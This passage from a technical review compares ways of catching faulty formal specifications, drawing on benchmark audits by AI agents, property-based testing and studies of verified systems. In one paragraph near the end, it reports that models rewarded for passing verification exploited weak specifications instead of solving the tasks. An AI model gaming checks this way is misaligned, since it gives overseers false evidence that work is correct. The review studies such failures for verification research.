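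|---|---|
| Suppressed alarm trigger | 64 of 64 |
| Missing condition for changing mode | 63 of 64 |
| Wrong value | 62 of 64 |
| Wrong limit | 60 of 64 |
| All | 249 of 256 (97.3%) |

The 95% interval for the total is 94.5% to 98.7%. But a high rate is almost guaranteed, because a solver that can decide such questions will find any difference in meaning between two formulas. The seven misses were presumably changes that did not alter the formula's meaning, given the background facts.

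Hall and Eiers's second test is more informative because it starts from text. They rewrote each requirement by hand to contain a plausible fault, such as a changed threshold, and a language model formalized the new version. The solver found a difference from the original formula in 63 of 64 cases. In the other case, VERIMED's list of variables couldn't express the difference. The result suggests that the model usually preserves changes in the text instead of, for example, silently replacing a strange threshold with a familiar one.

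Neither test shows that a reviewer would notice these errors, because the solver had the original formula to compare with, and an engineer checking a new formula has no correct version. In the second test, all 64 altered sets of requirements were still consistent, so a consistency check alone, which doesn't need the original, would have caught none of the errors. When the dialysis fluid was too cold, one altered requirement called for the opposite of disconnecting the patient and sounding an alarm. Hall and Eiers do not report whether their checks for vacuity and redundancy would have flagged any of the altered requirements.

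Comparing a formula with the original also treats every change as a fault, even a correction. If someone replaced an original formula F3 with F2, the solver would report a difference, and the test would count this correction as a caught error.

The second test also lacked a control group of unaltered requirements. In VERIMED's ambiguity test, which encouraged varied output, the model's formulas for the same text disagreed for 12 of the 64 requirements. Some of the 63 detections may therefore reflect ordinary variation in the model's output. Formalizing the unaltered text again under the same conditions would show how often the comparison gives a false alarm.

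### A more realistic test

A better test would use mistakes that people and models have actually made while trying to write correct formulas. It could work as follows:

1. Collect real requirements whose authors are available. For each one, two experts who will take no part in the formalization separately decide which scenarios are acceptable, then discuss any differences. Their verdicts become the answer key.
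2. Several people and language models formalize the requirements without seeing the key. The researchers keep some formulas that agree with it and some that don't. The wrong ones serve as the planted errors, including those with several faults at once.
3. Reviewers receive a requirement and one formula for it, but no correct formula to compare it with. Chance decides who gets a right formula and who gets a wrong one, and which checking method each reviewer uses.
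4. The reviewers don't know how many formulas are wrong. In one group the share might be 5%, and in another 30%, to see whether people become less careful when errors are rare.
5. The researchers report how many wrong formulas the reviewers caught and how many right ones they rejected. A third expert examines the rejected "right" formulas, since some may reveal mistakes in the key.

The fourth step matters because participants in a seeding experiment usually know there are errors to find. Schneider and colleagues told their teams to find as many faults as possible in a document that contained 99. In ordinary work, by contrast, a reviewer at a pump company may check formulas for weeks without finding a wrong one.

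Such a test would require many expert judgments. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 60 judgments of wrong formulas. If only 5% of the formulas are wrong, they need about 1,200 judgments in total for each checking method, or 40 from each of 30 reviewers. Few companies have 30 people who know infusion pumps well enough. Raising the share of wrong formulas to 30% would reduce the total to about 200, but reviewers would soon learn to expect errors.

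The test results would also depend on which scenarios the experts choose. If neither expert includes a late alarm, the key will list F3 as correct, and a reviewer's objection to it will look like a false positive unless the third expert sees the problem.

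## Which real misformalizations does each method catch?

Planted errors show how well a method finds mistakes that researchers thought of. To learn about mistakes that people made by accident and overlooked, we can study formal specifications that their writers had already checked and published.

### Eighty faulty references

CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming tasks for testing AI systems that write verified programs in Lean. Each task has an English description and a human-written formal specification that serves as the reference answer. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as high-quality and states that its specifications do not allow vacuous solutions.

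Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, using three AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. For each task, an agent wrote its own specification from the description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If this was impossible, the agent had to argue either that one of the two specifications was wrong or that both were defensible readings of the text. In a separate run, the agents wrote programs for the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct.

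The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 references, and Thakur and colleagues accepted every finding. In an 81st task, the reference was sound but a helper function was faulty. The list of faults came from Claude's runs, so the other two agents offer a partly independent check. Between them, they reported the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 tasks, but GPT-5.4 also did so in 8 tasks whose references the audit classed as sound.

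| Fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then", or the reverse | 15 | A modulus must be positive, so no result is acceptable when it is 0 |
| Missing brackets | 12 | A function that should swap upper and lower case may return the text unchanged |
| A rule that also covers invalid inputs | 7 | No result is acceptable for text in the wrong format |
| A clause that is trivially true | 3 | The rule that the result must be the longest string has no effect |
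| A trivial existence claim | 2 | An empty list passes as the list of distinct elements |
| Lean's treatment of numbers, types and lists | 11 | Subtraction stops at 0, so a negative score counts as 0 |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | The formula picks the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| Missing constraint or special case | 12 | Zero is allowed where the text asks for positive numbers |
| Extra constraint | 2 | The tolerance is too tight for a result rounded to two decimals |

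Five references appear in two rows. Of the 80, 48 contained at least one slip in writing Lean. In the alarm example, a fault from the first row would be writing G(p ∧ a), which requires the overrun never to stop, instead of G(p → a). The same slip can make one specification impossible to satisfy and another empty, so you can't always tell from the kind of fault whether a formula is too strong or too weak.

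The errors in Claude's own specifications were different. They were rarely slips in Lean and most often missing constraints. This difference probably helped the audit, because a comparison can't expose a mistake that both specifications contain.

In 13 further tasks, the agent's specification and the reference were both defensible. For example, one task asks for the positive numbers in a list, and the reference accepts them in any order, while Claude's version required the original order. Claude later wrote up to four readings of each task where it had not matched the reference in an earlier run. The reference was sound for 24 of these tasks, and Claude's readings included the reference's in only 9 of them. A language model's list of candidate formulas can therefore easily omit the intended one.

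### What a proof of equivalence can miss

Comparing specifications exposed most of the faults. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half, because a program can satisfy a faulty specification. During the proof attempts, Claude blamed the reference specification in 44 of the 81 tasks, but in 34 others it wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty reference. These 34 included 13 of the 17 references with the kinds of fault that usually make a specification too weak, and 21 of the other 64.

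A proof of equivalence can hide a fault too. Seven runs proved a specification equivalent to the reference in a faulty task. In three of them the agent had repeated the reference's mistake, and in two it had used the faulty helper function. The last two proofs were vacuous. CLEVER states that specifications P and Q are equivalent as

∀f [(∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x))]

where f is a program and x an input. In words, the same programs satisfy both specifications. If no program can satisfy P and none can satisfy Q, both sides are false for every f, so the theorem is true however much P and Q differ.

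In the alarm example, no controller can satisfy either F1 or F3 together with rule M, which keeps the alarm silent during maintenance. "F1 and M" and "F3 and M" would therefore count as equivalent under this theorem, although F3 allows a late alarm and F1 does not.

Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each specification, since no program can satisfy an impossible one. Proof attempts exposed some faults that the comparisons had missed. GPT-5.4 found four faulty references only when it tried to prove programs correct, and Kimi found seven this way. When the agents wrote programs for their own specifications, they also found vacuous, contradictory and overly weak specifications that had passed the equivalence check.

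### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

Proofs in Lean take a lot of work, so Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, look for counterexamples with property-based testing, which generates many random cases and checks whether any of them breaks a stated property. They use it to test the specification itself, whereas programmers normally use it to test a program against a specification they trust.

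The method resembles Lahiri's test with altered outputs. Software takes an input with its intended output and checks that the specification covers the input (admissibility), accepts the intended output (soundness), and rejects every other output (uniqueness).

There are often infinitely many possible outputs, so the software can only search for a wrong one that passes. Random outputs are rarely close enough to the right one to be informative, so the software also makes small changes to the right output, such as adding 1 to a number or deleting an element from a list.

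One specification describes a function that returns the last position of a value in a sorted list, or −1 if the value is absent. For an empty list and the value 0, the specification accepts the correct answer, −1, but also accepts 0. This is because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a formula looks up a position that doesn't exist, and 0 is the value sought. The specification also accepts −2, because it sets no lower limit on the result. Requiring the result to lie between −1 and the last position in the list fixes both errors.

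Another task requires a number in binary with "db" at each end. The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the code for "0". Lean's subtraction stops at 0, so "/", which has a lower code, also becomes 0. For the number 0, the specification therefore accepts both "db0db" and "db/db". A random generator would almost never produce "db/db", but changing one character of the right answer can.

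Feng and Sergey tested 104 specifications from CLEVER that a script could convert into the required form, and 188 from VERINA, a Lean benchmark that *Verina* (2025) describes as manually curated. The tests flagged 18 from CLEVER and 13 from VERINA, about 10% of the total. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) breaks down CLEVER's 18 into 16 weak specifications, one that may be wrong in another way, and one bug in a reference program. The tests that exposed VERINA's 13 faults took 9 minutes, while checking equivalence with an AI prover took about 8 hours. The prover check contributed to a final total of 16 faults in VERINA.

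Together, the two studies of CLEVER suggest that testing caught roughly a quarter of the faults in the specifications tested. Testing flagged 17 of the 104 specifications, and the audit also judged 14 of these faulty. The audit found 80 faults across the whole benchmark, so about 52 would be among the 104 tested if the faults were spread evenly.

The audit classified two of the other three as ambiguous, because it is unclear from the text whether a list has to stay in order. Thakur and colleagues accepted both that these two specifications were too weak and that they were defensible readings. Like scoring with faulty programs, the uniqueness check is unsuitable for requirements that leave a choice open. Feng and Sergey acknowledge this limit and propose checking instead that all accepted outputs are equivalent in a sense the user defines.

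Testing is also weaker against specifications that are too strong. Feng and colleagues tested specifications that a language model had written for VERINA's tasks. Testing caught two of the seven faulty ones that had passed a review by a language model. The other five were all too strong. Some added a rule that wasn't in the text, such as how to break a tie, and others rejected correct answers in unusual cases that no test covered.

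### Specifications of verified systems

Larger verified systems have faults similar to those in short benchmark tasks. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. One was IronFleet, whose specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. A network sometimes delivers a message twice, so a request to add 1 to a counter could add 2.

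IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, so the gap caused no failure. But when Fonseca and colleagues switched off this protection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and had not meant to guarantee exactly-once behaviour. Whether this counts as a misformalization therefore depends on whose intent matters, the developers' or that of programmers who build on IronFleet and expect each request to run once.

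Two kinds of check expose the gap. One is to break the program deliberately and see whether it still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes random changes to a program. In three functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that lacked the protection and still passed. *MutDafny* (2025) applies the same idea to Dafny programs. The other check is to work out what the specification allows in a specific scenario. Fonseca and colleagues proved that if a client adds 1 to a counter once, the specification allows the counter to show any value. They tried both checks after they knew about the gap, so although the checks can reveal it, they did not show that an engineer unaware of it would have found it.

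*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a flaw that Notional Finance discovered in January 2022 in a verified smart contract already in use. The flaw allowed double spending. People had inspected the specification but missed that part of it was vacuous, so a faulty contract could pass verification. A vacuity check like the one in Certora's guide targets this kind of error.

Goldweber and colleagues then tested the specifications of six verified systems and found ten errors, at least one in each system.

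| Where the first hint came from | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic search for outputs that the specification leaves unconstrained | 5 | An encryption function could return a single zero byte for every message |
| Small proofs about hand-written cases | 3 | The model of an attacker on a blockchain protocol left out something a real attacker could do |
| Stricter specifications that the existing program also satisfies | 2 | A file server could answer certain requests with an error every time |

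The three errors in the blockchain protocol's specification largely cancelled each other out. One made the specification too strong and two made it too weak, and the proof of the whole system still passed. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected the first error alone, the proof failed. The search for stricter specifications resembles Purandare and Somenzi's test for vacuity. Across all the specifications in the experiment, including simple ones written for it, 13 of the 61 stricter versions were false alarms.

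Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained language models to write verified Dafny programs by rewarding them for passing verification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. An engineer could use this behaviour as a check by asking a model for the most trivial program that satisfies a specification and showing it to the expert.

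### Which method for which error?

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Shown" means the method exposed an error nobody had planted in at least one study, even if the researchers already knew about it. "Argued" means the method should be able to expose such errors, but the evidence is only an argument or an artificial example. "No" means the method cannot detect them. "Tests and mutants" covers property-based testing and deliberate changes to programs or specifications.

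| Error | Vacuity and related checks | Consistency and realizability | Back-translation | Round trip | Scenarios | Separate formalizations | Tests and mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable trigger | Shown | No | Argued | No | Argued | Shown | Shown |
| Contradiction | Argued | Shown | Argued | No | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Unimplementable demand | No | Shown | Argued | No | Argued | Shown | Argued |
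| Too weak | Shown | No | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Too strong | Argued | Shown | Argued | Argued | Shown | Shown | Argued |
| Wrong boundary | No | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Shown | Shown |
| Ambiguous text | No | No | Argued | No | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Wrong vocabulary | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Missing requirement | No | No | No | No | Shown | No | Shown |

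A method can be rated "Shown" for an error it doesn't catch reliably. Round trips have that rating for weak formulas because Hall and Eiers's check flagged some that had lost a condition, but an accurate round trip would approve those same formulas.

Separate formalizations do well mainly because of the Lean audit. The agents began with the English text, so they had no reason to repeat slips like missing brackets. One CLEVER specification is meant to sort a list in ascending order if a certain sum is odd and in descending order if it is even. Because brackets are missing, its condition requires the sum to be both odd and even, so it can never be met and any output passes. Both the audit and random testing caught this. Separate formalizers would do much worse on an ambiguous sentence that most readers interpret in the same way.

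The realizability entry for formulas that are too strong is based on the infusion pump whose flow had to equal the trickle rate. A realizability check would still miss F1, because a controller can satisfy it.

The evidence on whether scenarios catch real errors comes from the hand-written cases in *IronSpec* and the review of the airline's refund policy. PICK's success rates come from candidate lists that researchers had prepared. Most back-translation cells are marked "argued" because few studies have measured which errors a human reader notices.

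### Wrong vocabulary and missing requirements

No method in the table detects that a symbol measures the wrong thing. For example, a pump may calculate volume from its rotations. If a tube leaks, that volume is wrong in every formula, every back-translation, and a scenario that shows it as "401 mL".

This kind of mismatch between a model and the world has caused verified systems to fail. Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, 11 were in or around the unverified code that connected the verified programs to the network and the disk, and 9 of those made servers crash or hang. One system's server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces, because it assumed that a single read from the network would return the whole request. Another system's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

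The researchers tested this connecting code directly, using software that duplicated and reordered messages and simulated disk errors, and detected 10 of the 11 bugs. The equivalent test for the pump would be to deliver saline into a measuring jug, with and without a leak in the tube, and compare the amount collected with the volume the controller reports. Someone who knows the hardware has to choose the test conditions, because the formula doesn't include the possibility of a leak.

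Missing requirements are slightly easier to find. The dialysis case study requires the software to stop the blood flow as well as sound an alarm, but none of the five formulas covers the flow. If the controller stops the flow anyway, an engineer who deletes that code and finds that the proof still passes has good reason to ask the expert whether the flow must stop. Changing the program exposes IronFleet's gap in the same way. This method works only when someone has already implemented the behaviour that the formal requirements omit.

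If the controller never stops the blood flow, there is nothing to delete. The expert might still notice the problem while watching a simulated treatment, as Maoz and Ringert noticed a missing rule when their forklift broke. But this works only if the simulation shows the blood flow, and a tool that generates runs from the alarm formulas will show only the bolus, the volume and the alarm.
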